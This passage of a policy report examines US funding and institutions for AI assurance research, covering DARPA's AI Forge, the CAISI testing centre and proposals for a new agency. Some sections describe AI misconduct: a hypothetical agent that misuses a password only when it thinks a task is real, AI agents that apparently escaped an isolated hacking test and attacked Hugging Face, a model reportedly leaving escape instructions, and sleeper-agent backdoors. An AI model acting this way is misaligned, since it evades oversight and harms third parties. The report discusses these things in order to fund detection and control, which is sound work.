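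The checks could hurt the programme because the field depends heavily on foreign students and postdocs. If a postdoc joins after the award and her approval takes three months, she misses a quarter of the project. A cautious professor may choose a less qualified citizen instead. If that happens often, the programme will lose good researchers even though nobody has formally excluded them.

Other rules make it easier for universities to apply. DARPA doesn't require them to have an existing federal contract, and they can apply while still setting up the basic computer security that government contractors need, as long as they meet the requirements by the time of the award.

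### Open licences

DARPA told universities in June not to respond if they were unwilling to share intellectual property. Project teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change the software, including in commercial products. GovSignals encourages the Apache 2.0 licence, and the government can approve others that are equally permissive. Apache 2.0 explicitly permits the use of any patents that contributors hold on the code they contribute.

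Teams must also disclose older intellectual property their project relies on. Otherwise a university could release an open tool that works only with software nobody else is allowed to use.

The rule suits a programme whose results are useful only if companies adopt them. Rival companies are more likely to use a tool that none of them owns, and outside researchers can look for its flaws. Universities give up possible licence income, which may matter to some administrators, but this is a small loss in return for public funding.

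Open release is harder to justify for attack tools. A program that finds ways to take over AI agents would help an enemy's hackers as well as the army's testers, and a permissive licence makes it available to both. The council might need to treat such projects differently, for example by publishing the defence and the measurements first. DARPA faces a similar choice with SABER's attacks on military vehicles.

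### Awards and the second cycle

After the first cycle closed, GovSignals' public counter showed no active projects or published results. The counter may have been out of date, or the council may have picked winners without announcing them. Still, well over a year after the Action Plan was published, the programme had no publicly visible research under way.

In late November, the GovSignals website listed the challenges for the second cycle and still carried a notice that the next schedule would be published on 23 October. The agencies had therefore revised the research agenda before the first projects had produced anything that could inform the revision.

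Marge promised "6-month venture cycles" in place of slow government procurement, but six months is the time between calls, and each project runs for twelve. If the first teams start in January 2027, DARPA should update the challenges twice before those teams finish. The updates can take account of new AI models and other people's research, but not of final results from AI Forge's own first projects. If the programme follows its plan, later updates will also come before the most recent projects have finished.

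### Whether a year is long enough

The best argument for short projects is that AI changes too fast for long ones. Joshua Elliott found this when a language model replaced most of what the teams he funded had built. A one-year limit reduces the amount of work that can be lost this way, and a team whose idea fails can return six months later with a new one.

A year is enough to check whether a known method works on a newer model, to build a benchmark or to attack a set of published defences. It also falls within the 6 to 18 months in which Anthropic's interpretability team now wants its research to be useful. But Anthropic's researchers already have jobs, computing and access to the models. A university may need several months to hire a postdoc, and the hypothetical budget above depends on five. A project will therefore have a full year of research only if most of its team is already in place,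 which favours established groups over newcomers.

The June list also contains problems that nobody is likely to solve in a year. DARPA wants a broadly applicable causal science of model behaviour, and groups of agents that an enemy can't manipulate into catastrophe. HACMS took four and a half years to protect vehicles with existing mathematical methods. O'Brien and colleagues recommended two to five years for the hardest security problems.

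One-year awards can still contribute to such problems if good projects can continue. The current process ends with the demonstration, and a team that wants more money apparently has to submit a new abstract under the challenges current at that time. DARPA has a Transition Council that can add money to established programmes once the main technical obstacle has been overcome and the remaining task is to spread the results. A similar route for individual projects would let the council fund many teams for a year and then give the best two or three a further $3 million each. It would also give doctoral students some chance of finishing their work.

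### Who should manage the research

AI Forge depends heavily on one official, Marge. SIGDIAL's *Keynote Speaker*, the conference's introduction to his talk, calls him the programme's architect. Before joining DARPA, he worked at the Army Research Laboratory on conversational AI and human-robot interaction. That is a good background for work on operators who have to understand and direct AI systems, but it is less directly relevant to the internal mechanisms of language models or to data poisoning, so he will need specialist advice on much of the programme.

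DARPA hired him in January 2023, and he must leave by January 2029 under its six-year limit. If the first projects run from January 2027 to January 2028, he will have at most a year left when they end, so a successor may have to decide what to do with most of the results. The Governing Council and Riverside Research could provide some continuity, which is another reason to have them.

Nobody appears to have counted how many people could do this job. O'Brien and colleagues found 515 researchers to invite to their survey of AI reliability and security, which gives a rough idea of the field's size. Far fewer would have broad technical knowledge, a talent for organising others and a willingness to take a temporary government post. AI companies compete for many of the same people and can pay them much more. Kraprayoon's proposed fellowship would have trained some new managers, but AI Forge has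 no equivalent.

A traditional DARPA programme needs a manager who can tell when an interpretability method is failing and what to try instead. A council that awards one-year projects needs less expertise, because it mainly has to choose projects well twice a year and can get advice from the companies. If skilled managers are scarce, the council may be the better arrangement, even though it gives up much of what makes an ARPA-style agency different from NSF.

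DARPA said at the launch that the forum of universities, companies and officials would "fund, guide, and manage" the projects. Companies and universities can help guide the projects, but neither should have the final say over the money, since the companies supply the models under study and the universities receive the awards. The government therefore needs at least a few specialists of its own. A second programme manager with a background in interpretability or AI security would cost very little compared with the awards, and could take over when Marge leaves.

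## CAISI: the testing centre's part in government research

AI Forge's teams will demonstrate their results to the council that chose them, which leaves open who will test those results independently. CAISI is the obvious candidate because its staff see first-hand where current tests fail.

### Three names since 2023

The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, it started with a budget of $10 million and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It also worked with its British counterpart to evaluate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first time the two governments had tested a model together.

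The Trump administration kept most of this work but dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to rename the institute and keep its responsibilities largely the same. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him describing a place where people could ask, "Has someone checked out this model?" He added that the government was not going to regulate AI.

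The testing centre's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to NIST's page on the centre. The change follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", and agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI". By the next day, NIST had retitled an old page on its AI work *Super intelligence* (2017).

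AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but NIST's "commercial SI systems" are the same products the centre was already testing. The centre's duties closely match those announced in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI". NIST's page still refers to the Department of Defense, a year after the department began using its new name.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. The definition may matter more than the name, because if Congress or the agencies adopted a narrow one, the centre might have less reason to test ordinary models that many people use.

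### Money, agreements and a bill to make the centre permanent

The Commerce Department was able to rename the centre twice because no statute established it or set its name. For the same reason, a future secretary could close it without legislation.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would change that. Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced the bill on 26 February, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would order NIST's director to set up the centre within 90 days. The bill uses the name the centre had at the time, so passing it unchanged would restore "artificial intelligence" to the centre's name.

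The bill lists 17 functions. Several are close to what the centre does now, such as working out how to test AI systems and checking how good existing tests are. Others have little to do with testing, such as listing occupations that need more training and studying how the government could use AI against fraud. The bill would also create a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups, which the director would have to consult every quarter.

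The senators were careful not to create a regulator. The bill would protect the centre from a hostile commerce secretary, but it would give the director no new enforcement powers. The centre would work from public information and whatever companies chose to provide, so a company could still refuse to hand over a model.

When Lutnick announced CAISI in 2025, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The White House has requested $27 million for the centre, nearly three times the initial budget given by the wiki. NIST's page for the centre gives no budget or staff numbers. If half of the $27 million paid for staff, at $300,000 each including benefits and overhead, the centre could employ 45 people to cover subjects ranging from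 biological weapons to government purchasing.

The centre's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these cover pre-release evaluations for national security risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), a repost of news coverage, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to these evaluations in May 2026. If the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI still stand, the centre has arrangements with five major American developers, any of which could presumably withdraw.

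### Testing models, writing guidance and advising agencies

The centre also tests models after release, especially Chinese ones that anyone can download. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre's duties include looking for backdoors in foreign systems, which nobody can yet do reliably. IARPA's TrojAI programme, for which NIST ran the tests, ended with detectors that barely beat chance on language models trained to follow instructions.

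Much of CAISI's other work is guidance on measurement. One NIST document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its score is exactly 80% if those 100 questions are all that matter, but if they are a sample from thousands of possible questions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and a rival that scored 84% may be no better. Many published comparisons do not specify which case applies.

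In November the centre published a draft on measuring *uplift*, the extra help an AI system gives a person with a task such as making a weapon. An evaluator might give 50 novices internet access and another 50 both internet access and the model. If 10 people in the first group and 15 in the second complete a harmless stand-in for the task, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, though with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the public can comment until 22 February 2027.

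The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through USAi, a shared platform. This could create the pressure from buyers that the Action Plan's recommendations on interpretability and robustness lacked.

### The executive order of June 2026

The president's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigned CAISI no new duties by name. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and gave them 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days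 before releasing it to other trusted partners.

These agencies have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. The May draft had left the secretary out, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for the framework, and the order does not list the commerce secretary among the officials to consult on that decision.

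Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new assessments might build on CAISI's evaluations. That would be sensible because the centre already has agreements with developers and experience of testing their models. But its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the NSA is now responsible for the more sensitive cybersecurity work. The order's benchmarking process covers only cyber abilities, so it excludes the centre's evaluations of biological and chemical risks.

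The split also affects AI Forge's researchers, who are meant to work in the open. DARPA can tell 129 universities when the centre finds that an unclassified test no longer works, but if the NSA finds the same failure in a classified test, most of the people who might fix it may never hear about it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, the president announced another rival source of authority, a Super Intelligence Force to work on AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed religious organisations, consumers and AI companies among those it would consult.

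The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reported that the force would commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. That subject is close to AI Forge's agenda, so the report could strengthen the case for funding the research or for giving the centre more to do.

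Two other plans could take work away from the centre. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, will build a system for AI companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such incidents are useful to testers because they reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The centre has published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, but the reports will go first to a system run from the Pentagon. Unless Michael's office passes them on promptly, the centre will be late to learn what its tests missed.

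Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body with its own safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). NIST staff already help companies develop voluntary standards. An industry body could adopt the centre's tests, which would make them much more influential, or it could write easier ones instead.

### What the centre has done in AI Forge

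CAISI helped DARPA and NSF develop AI Forge and is one of its sponsors. Little else about its role is public. The programme's published rules give the centre no separate part in choosing projects or testing their results. None of the 20 items on NIST's list of AI news in early December was about AI Forge.

The centre may be doing more than is publicly known, such as advising on which evaluation problems to include. But no awards have been announced, so it has no results to test yet. DARPA and NSF could still give it the testing role that NIST had in TrojAI.

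### Following one problem from test to research and back

A hypothetical case of a model that recognises tests illustrates how the agencies could divide the work.

Suppose the centre gives an AI agent 500 office tasks, each with an accessible password that the agent has no permission to use. The agent misuses the password in 4% of tasks when it believes the work is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 450 of the 500 tasks, the evaluators will on average see two misuses and report a rate of 0.4%, a tenth of the rate customers will experience.

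The centre is well placed to notice that something is wrong, perhaps because companies' incident reports don't match its scores. Its research blog already has an article on a related problem, AI agents that cheat in evaluations. But finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested is a research problem. DARPA and NSF could ask universities to find a reliable sign of that suspicion in the model's internal activity. In its June list, AI Forge instead asked for tests that change too often for a model to recognise.

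A university team might then train a probe, like those TrojAI's testers used, to pick out the 50 tasks the agent took to be real. If the agent misused passwords in two of those 50, the result would be the correct rate of 4%. But 50 tasks are too few to rely on, because there is a 13% chance that the agent would misuse no passwords in any of them. To get 500 such tasks, the centre would need to run 5,000 in total.

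The probe would also have to be extremely accurate. If it caught 90% of the suspicious runs and raised no false alarms, it would still leave 45 of them mixed in with the 50 that the agent took to be real. The evaluators would see two misuses in 95 runs, or about 2%, which is half the true rate. The tasks that look real to the agent may also be easier or duller than the others, giving it less incentive to cheat. The team could check this by suppressing the model's internal signal of suspicion and repeating the same tasks.

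The work would then return to the centre, whose staff could try the probe on models the university had never seen, including unreleased ones if the developers agreed. They would need access to the models' internal activity, and the public descriptions of the centre's agreements do not show that it has this access. If the probe worked, NIST could publish a method for others to use, and the General Services Administration could ask for the test when agencies buy AI agents.

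This process could take 21 months, with up to six spent waiting for AI Forge's next call, twelve on the project and three on public comments on the guidance. Choosing a team, signing a subcontract and validating the result would take more time. The model that prompted the research would probably be obsolete by then, and the probe would need retraining for its successor.

### Whether the same agency should fund and test

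That delay is the best reason to let the testing centre fund research itself. Its staff could describe the problem to a university team and try the first version of the probe a few weeks later. They would also know what an evaluator can use, which would keep researchers from perfecting a method that needs 5,000 runs when the budget allows 500. Britain's AI Security Institute already does both testing and research funding, and some American proposals would expand the centre along similar lines.

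Expertise is scarce as well. The people who can judge a proposal on models that recognise when they are being tested are largely the same people who can design tests for this, and the government has few of them. If DARPA, NSF and NIST each try to hire their own, they will compete with one another as well as with the AI companies. The Senate bill would partly address this by combining testing and research in a testbed programme run jointly by NIST and the Department of Energy. The programme would assess AI systems, support research and development, and look for ways to make tests cheaper. The bill would also require a hackathon on security flaws, similar to the one in the Action Plan.

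Funding research creates a conflict of interest for the centre only when it grades work it has paid for, not when it uses a test it funded to evaluate a company's model. The usual argument for separating research funding from testing is that an agency that has spent $1.5 million on a method would like it to work, so its staff may judge it too generously. The overrated detectors in TrojAI are good evidence for this concern. One of the national laboratories could check the tests that the centre funds.

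Keeping companies' trust is a harder problem. Developers give the centre access to unreleased models because they expect it to keep what it learns confidential, whereas AI Forge research teams are meant to publish their work under open licences. A developer might share less if the same office were also paying professors to write papers about the weaknesses it had found. To address this, the Senate bill would allow only the centre and the company concerned to see material the company marked confidential, and would exempt that material from freedom of information requests.

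But that protection would also obstruct the division of labour. The centre could tell DARPA and NSF about a failed test only in an aggregated form that didn't identify the developer. With five or so companies taking part, a useful description of the failure might reveal whose model it was. A combined agency would at least have staff who had seen the problem and could write a research call with it in mind. The centre already has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data and models without copying them. Such software might let outside researchers run an experiment on a private model and receive only the result.

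One argument against a merger is that the centre, at its present size, would lose focus. Writing calls for proposals, judging the proposals and supervising projects is a full-time job, as it is at DARPA. The centre has perhaps 45 staff, so assigning even six of them to research funding would seriously weaken testing. The 17 functions in the Senate bill would stretch the remaining staff further.

The centre would not be neutral even if research funding were kept separate from testing. Its official duties include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. It also assesses Chinese models that compete with American ones. A buyer in Brazil or India might reasonably wonder whether the centre would publish a result that embarrassed an American company. These duties threaten its independence more than a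 modest research budget would.

For now, it would be better to leave large awards with DARPA and NSF and give the centre a formal part at the start and end of each project. It would help write the evaluation challenges and test the finished methods on models the teams had not seen. It could also have a small fund, perhaps $3 million a year, for urgent problems with its own tests that can't wait for AI Forge's next call. This needs an agreement among the three agencies and enough money for the centre's extra work, but no new law.

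## Proposals for a separate AI assurance research agency

Dividing the work among DARPA, NSF and CAISI gives defence bodies most of the influence over the research and leaves the testing to CAISI, a small centre. A separate civilian agency, with its own programme managers and budget from Congress, could in principle fix both problems. However, no American think tank appears to have published a full plan for one. The existing proposals range from new programmes inside DARPA and NSF to new offices and regulators, and most of the larger ones are for something other than an ARPA for AI assurance.

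### A joint office for AI security

The proposal closest to a new research agency is the AI Security Office. Evan Miyazono, founder of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, proposed it in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay the Institute for Progress published in August 2025. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor, such as a military model that becomes unreliable whenever somebody mentions a certain city. Miyazono thought TrojAI was working on the right problem, but on too small a scale and without enough contact with the companies that build frontier models.

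The office would begin with a $250 million pilot. A red team would test whether it could sabotage leading companies' models through their training, and a blue team would assess the available defences and look for gaps. Miyazono loosely modelled the pilot on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a government red team probed military networks and civilian infrastructure. The weaknesses it found led to the task force that preceded US Cyber Command. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a multibillion-dollar programme.

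The secretaries of defence and commerce could set up the office by signing an agreement, so it could open sooner than an agency that needs a new law. They would choose its director together. A deputy from the Commerce Department would deal with AI companies and standards bodies, and a deputy from DARPA would choose who carries out the research. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff, some of them in Silicon Valley to attract people who won't move to the East Coast.

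About 80% of the money would go to outside teams, through other transaction agreements and prizes. If the pilot lasted a year, that would leave $50 million, or $250,000 for each of 200 employees, including their offices and equipment. Recruiting from frontier AI companies is hard on that budget, so the office would depend heavily on its contractors.

The plan keeps DARPA's contracting methods but weakens the programme manager. A committee of three senior officials would meet every quarter and vote on new projects and on moving money between existing ones. If that rule covered small changes, a manager who found that an approach was failing the day after a meeting would have to wait three months to move its funding. The office would do little to reduce defence influence, since the deputy defence secretary would chair the committee and DARPA's deputy would pick the teams.

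### An enlarged CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+", which would stay in the Commerce Department. It would have separate divisions for testing models, responding to emergencies, and research on alignment, control and security. It would pay others to do some of this research.

CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. To compete with companies for them, it would use special powers to hire outside the normal civil service process and offer higher pay scales and retention bonuses. At $300,000 per person, the technical staff would cost $24 million to $45 million a year, leaving $43 million to $110 million for everything else, including outside research.

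Much of the set-up cost comes from a computing facility secure enough to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services. It could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The centre needs this security because some tests require a complete copy of a model, which would be extremely valuable to a thief. Interpretability researchers need the same access to a model's internals, so the facility would solve one of the main problems facing AI Forge's university teams if the centre let them use it.

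The memo also proposes making the director of CAISI+ the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the power to call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. This might bring the centre more money and attention, but the same experts would be needed for both emergencies and research. The director could easily postpone long-term projects to prepare urgent briefings for the president.

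The plan called for the centre to reach full capacity by early 2027, a target it will miss by a wide margin. The $27 million the White House requested for 2027 is 40% of the memo's lowest annual figure. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft AI law that would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Later that month, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

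Another memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, proposes a new federally funded research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department. Such a centre is run for the government by a university, nonprofit or company, so it can usually offer better salaries than a government office. The new centre would mainly do its own research, which would make it harder to drop a failing approach because its own staff would be working on it.

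### New bodies with other jobs

Some proposals go further in creating an independent body but give it different work. The advocacy group ControlAI wanted to turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent agency outside its department, with responsibility for security and regulation. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) calls for an independent research institution with a long time horizon and a role like the RAND Corporation's in nuclear strategy. It would study how to think about governing AI, starting with a shared vocabulary, rather than how to make models reliable.

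The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes compelling the leading AI companies to join a public-private project, overseen by officials at the Department of Energy or a civilian agency such as NIST. Compulsory participation would give researchers much better access to frontier models than AI Forge's voluntary arrangements, but no research agency has the powers over companies that it would require.

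Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation, in August 2026. In the plan, "assurance" means that government examiners check whether a developer's safety practices meet federal standards. It covers developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The examiners could work in one body with a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers, or in several agencies. The plan proposes an inspectorate, so somebody else would still have to fund most of the research behind the good testing methods the examiners would need.

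### The Reliable AI Research Act

The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is a much more modest proposal that would order the Department of Homeland Security to start at least one prize competition on interpretability and another on adversarial robustness within 270 days of the bill becoming law. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 3 December 2025.

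The interpretability competition could reward a method, an interpretable model or basic research. Judges would have to consider whether an entry advances widely applicable principles, helps in high-risk uses and is likely to lead to standards. The robustness competition is for models that resist attack in at least one important application. It could include a red-teaming phase, which would be a better test than developers' own scores.

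The bill authorises $10 million in total for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. If the department split it evenly and had no other costs, each competition would have $5 million, enough for three AI Forge projects at the maximum award. The drafting is also careless, because the bill authorises the money "to carry out this section", and that section contains only the authorisation.

Representative August Pfluger introduced a House version in September 2026. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026) described the $10 million as some of the first significant federal funding for the basic science of AI security, although the Pentagon had requested that much for GARD in 2024 alone and IARPA had spent years on TrojAI. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, still showed the Senate bill in committee at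 the start of September. The bill doesn't appear to have advanced since, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Prizes also favour contestants who can pay for their own work until they win. An AI company can do that easily, but a university team that needs two postdocs and a lot of computing usually can't. Homeland Security is an odd choice to run the competitions, because its own short-lived ARPA suffered from an unclear mission. The bill would require the department to consult NIST and NSF, which know more about the subject.

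According to his office, Representative Brad Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would fund ways to monitor for and prevent more specific dangers, namely AI systems developing self-preservation, self-replication or goals of their own. Sherman suggested spending "a few million" dollars. AI Forge's control challenges partly cover this work, though they mostly describe it in terms of what an operator intends.

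### Programmes to verify how computers are used

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow down automated AI research through international cooperation. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, responded with 23 recommendations. One was for DARPA and NSF to fund research on *AI verification*, which lets one party check how another is using its AI chips. For instance, if an American company agreed not to use its data centres for a dangerous kind of training, a Chinese company could confirm that it had kept its word.

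Verification concerns what people do with computers, whereas interpretability and robustness concern how a model behaves. One method is to rerun a random sample of a data centre's jobs and check that the results match what its owner reported. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs broke the agreement, an inspector who reran 100 random jobs would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one violation. Rerunning 300 would raise the chance to about 95%. The difficult parts are rerunning jobs without seeing the owner's secrets and making sure the owner hasn't hidden a second data centre.

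Dividing the work between DARPA and NSF would be much quicker than founding an agency. DARPA would build complete prototypes, and NSF would fund the underlying science. DARPA has a good precedent in Project Vela, its programme for monitoring Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. NSF could fund its share without new money from Congress by using its X-Labs initiative, to which it has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years.

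Fist and colleagues also proposed a verification consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to set goals, award grants and provide hardware for experiments. The Reliable AI Research Act's funding is small compared with the cost of the hardware alone. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Very few people work on verification, barely 50 worldwide by some optimistic estimates.

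The table runs from new programmes to new institutions and leaves out the proposals that are mainly for regulation or policy research.

| Proposal | Home | What would be new | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verification research | DARPA and NSF | Programmes in existing agencies | None given for DARPA; existing X-Labs money could pay for NSF's part |
| Reliable AI Research Act | Homeland Security | Two prize competitions | $10 million over five years |
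| CAISI+ | Commerce | Research and emergency divisions in an existing centre | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| National AI Laboratory | Sponsored by Commerce | A contractor-run research centre | None given here |
| AI Security Office | Commerce and Defense jointly | A joint office that funds outside teams | $250 million for the pilot |

### The Hugging Face break-in as an argument for funding

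On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Aaron Dorshow's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the incident to argue for research funding. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack anyone, and no line of code had caused the problem, so to fix it engineers would have to understand and change what the models had learned.

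Like the think tanks in 2025, Dorshow argued that AI companies won't do enough of this research. He said philanthropy has helped, but not on a large enough scale. He wanted Congress to create and fund research programmes, and called the Reliable AI Research Act a first step.

The incident is strong evidence that frontier companies can't yet reliably control their own agents, but weaker evidence about which research would help. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so better isolation and closer monitoring might have stopped the attack. OpenAI could have paid for both without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

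Other findings support Dorshow's position. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Interpretability research could make such motives easier to detect before an attack begins. Fist and colleagues mention reports that an OpenAI model left instructions for future models on how to escape containment, though the contents are still unclear. If the reports are right, rebuilding the test environment may not be enough.

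The market argument doesn't fit the break-in very well. The break-in seriously embarrassed OpenAI, which gives the company a reason to prevent another. But Hugging Face suffered much of the harm, and a company has less reason to prevent harm to others than to itself. Economists usually recommend liability or regulation for this kind of problem, at least as much as research grants. Some members of Congress turned to regulation within two days. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

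Hassan and Banks introduced their funding bill more than seven months before the break-in, so the break-in didn't prompt it either. Dorshow compared what the government could achieve to the Human Genome Project, which cost about $2.7 billion, but the bill he supports would spend less than half a percent of that.

### What happened to earlier agencies

Congress has created several agencies on DARPA's model, and their early years give some idea of what an AI assurance agency could expect.

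| Agency | Created | First substantial money | First awards | Time from law to award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA (intelligence) | 2006–2007, by the director of national intelligence | Classified | Inherited existing programmes | Not comparable |
| ARPA-E (energy) | August 2007 | $400 million, February 2009 | October 2009 | 26 months |
| ARPA-H (health) | March 2022 | $1 billion, March 2022 | August 2023 | 17 months |
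| ARPA-I (transport) | November 2021 | $3.2 million, December 2022 | Still gathering ideas in June 2024 | More than 31 months |

ARPA-E spent most of its first two years waiting for money. Congress authorised $300 million for its first year, but an authorisation only permits later spending, and the funds didn't arrive until the economic stimulus law of 2009. ARPA-E then announced 37 awards worth $151 million within eight months. ARPA-H had money from the start, because President Biden had made it a personal priority and asked for $6.5 billion.

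ARPA-I was established by law but received very little money. Its first $3.2 million would have covered two AI Forge projects at the maximum award, with nothing left for staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Listening Matters for Moonshot Programs* describes the national tour that the agency held from September 2023 to June 2024 to find out which problems it should work on. Wide consultation is a sensible way to choose problems, and it is also one of the few activities possible with so little funding.

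IARPA started faster by absorbing older intelligence research offices and their programmes. An AI assurance agency could do the same, for example by taking over NSF's share of AI Forge and the test models from TrojAI. Its managers would then have existing work to manage while they designed their own programmes.

If Congress passed a law and provided the money in July 2027, the new agency would make its first award in December 2028 at ARPA-H's pace. If the money came late, as it did for ARPA-E, the first award would come in September 2029. A four-year programme would then end in 2033, and researchers can't sensibly design experiments now for the models of that year.

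However, using existing agencies hasn't been quick either. More than 16 months after the Action Plan recommended a DARPA programme, AI Forge has announced no awards, even though it needed neither a new law nor a new agency. That delay is nearly as long as ARPA-H took to hire a director, build an organisation and pay its first team. An existing agency already has contracts and lawyers, but a new one may have a director whose only job is to get it working.

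### Whether a new agency would be worth it

The best reason for a new agency is that no existing body is responsible for protecting people outside the chain of command. A civilian agency could study what an AI system should do when its operator gives an unlawful order, or test whether a hospital's model fails patients in ways its buyers don't notice. It could also publish more freely than a defence agency. Independence might matter even more for verification, because a foreign government has to trust the technology. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that even civilian US involvement could reduce that trust, and DARPA's involvement would presumably reduce it more.

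But a new agency doesn't automatically provide this independence. The AI Security Office would answer to the Pentagon as well as to Commerce, and the director of CAISI+ would spend a good deal of time advising national security officials. Congress would have to write the civilian purpose into law and choose a parent department that won't redirect the agency whenever a military problem seems more urgent.

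A law can protect an agency's funding, as ARPA-E shows. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed closing it, but Congress kept funding it. By then ARPA-E had supporters among the universities and companies it had funded. ARPA-I had no such supporters when it most needed money, and an AI assurance agency would not have them in its first year, so a law that created the agency but left its funding for later would be a bad way to begin.

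A new agency with five programme managers, each running a programme the size of GARD, would need about $50 million a year for research, a twentieth of ARPA-H's first budget. Finding the managers could be harder than finding the money, and special pay would partly just move them from one government office to another. A new agency makes more sense if its independence attracts people who wouldn't work for the military.

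Duplicating research costs money but can be useful. If DARPA and a civilian agency both fund ways to detect hidden triggers, they may back different methods, and one may succeed where the other fails. But it would mostly waste money for each agency to build its own test models and negotiate separately for access to frontier models. CAISI could provide test models and arrange access for any agency that funded the research.

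A more serious objection is that the agency would have no obvious customer. Unlike DARPA and IARPA, ARPA-E has no built-in customer, so it employs specialists who help its teams find investors and companies to adopt their work. An AI assurance agency would depend on a handful of frontier companies to use its research, and they might ignore a safeguard that made their products slower or more expensive.

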